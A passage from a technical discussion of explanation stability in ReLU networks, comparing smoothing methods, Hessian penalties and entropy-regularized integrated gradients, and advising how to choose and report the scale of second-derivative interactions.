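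Dombrowski and colleagues tested this advice by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of the pixel range. They measured the correlation between the gradient explanations for the original and noisy images.

| Activation | Weight decay | Hessian penalty | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | none | none | 85.8% | 0.32 |
| ReLU | 0.005 | none | 86.1% | 0.62 |
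| Softplus, width 0.1 | none | none | 85.6% | 0.34 |
| Softplus, width 1 | none | none | 85.6% | 0.61 |
| Softplus, width 0.1 | none | 0.000001 | 85.7% | 0.73 |

Networks trained with a narrow softplus were barely more stable than ReLU networks, although they have no kinks. Stability depends on how much the gradient changes over the distance the noise covers, not on whether the change is smooth. Training with a penalty on the input Hessian worked better, but it requires a smooth activation because a ReLU network's computed Hessian is zero.

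Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, use smoothing to extend a theorem rather than to compute an explanation. As the input moves along a path, their method divides each change in the output among the input features. The shares depend on the squared gradients, and a temperature setting keeps them fairly even. The method needs only first derivatives, but its stability theorem assumes that the gradient changes at a bounded rate. To cover ReLU networks, Myana and colleagues apply the theorem to a version of the network smoothed with Gaussian noise.

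This extension is correct for the smoothed network but is of little use for the original. The bound on the gradient's rate of change is proportional to 1/σ, so the guarantee weakens without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original.

In experiments, however, kinks did not noticeably harm the method. Myana and colleagues measured the largest change in an explanation under small random changes to the image. On ResNet101, which uses ReLU, this change was 116 times smaller for their method than for the next best. On ViT-Base, which uses GELU, it was 31 times smaller. These ratios overstate the advantage, because the method spreads attribution evenly over many pixels, which makes every value small. On a measure that adjusts for the size of the attributions, the advantage was 12-fold on ResNet101 and 1.4-fold on ViT-Base. In tests of whether the highlighted pixels affect the prediction,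 the method's results were close to those of the best existing method on both networks.

### Choosing a scale

At a single input, any non-zero second derivative of a ReLU network's logit depends on a scale that the user sets by choosing a noise level, a softplus width, or a baseline and path. In parameter space, averaging over the data distribution removes the need for this choice, because the population Hessian does not depend on any smoothing width. An explanation of one prediction cannot use that average because it concerns a single input.

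The best way to justify a choice of scale is by the size of the change that the user cares about. The four-point difference measures whether two image regions matter jointly when both are removed, without derivatives. If the concern is sensor noise, σ should match the noise. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) makes a related point about interactions between a model's components. Even on a smooth function, a Hessian at one point approximates the interaction only for small enough changes, and the approximation does not apply directly at ReLU's kinks.

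Users can then test the choice by checking how well the resulting quadratic model predicts the original network's output at new points, as Torop and colleagues did. For images, some of those points should differ from the original image in realistic ways. Independent noise on every pixel rarely resembles the differences between real photographs, but SmoothHess can also use noise that is correlated between pixels.

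It also helps to repeat the calculation at several scales. In the memorised four-quadrant function, the estimate stayed near 2.5 as the noise variance changed by a factor of about 300, so the exact choice of variance hardly mattered. In the product network, the estimate at (1, 1) rises from almost zero to 0.24 and then falls as σ grows. An interaction that depends on scale like this is meaningful only if the user reports the scale with it.
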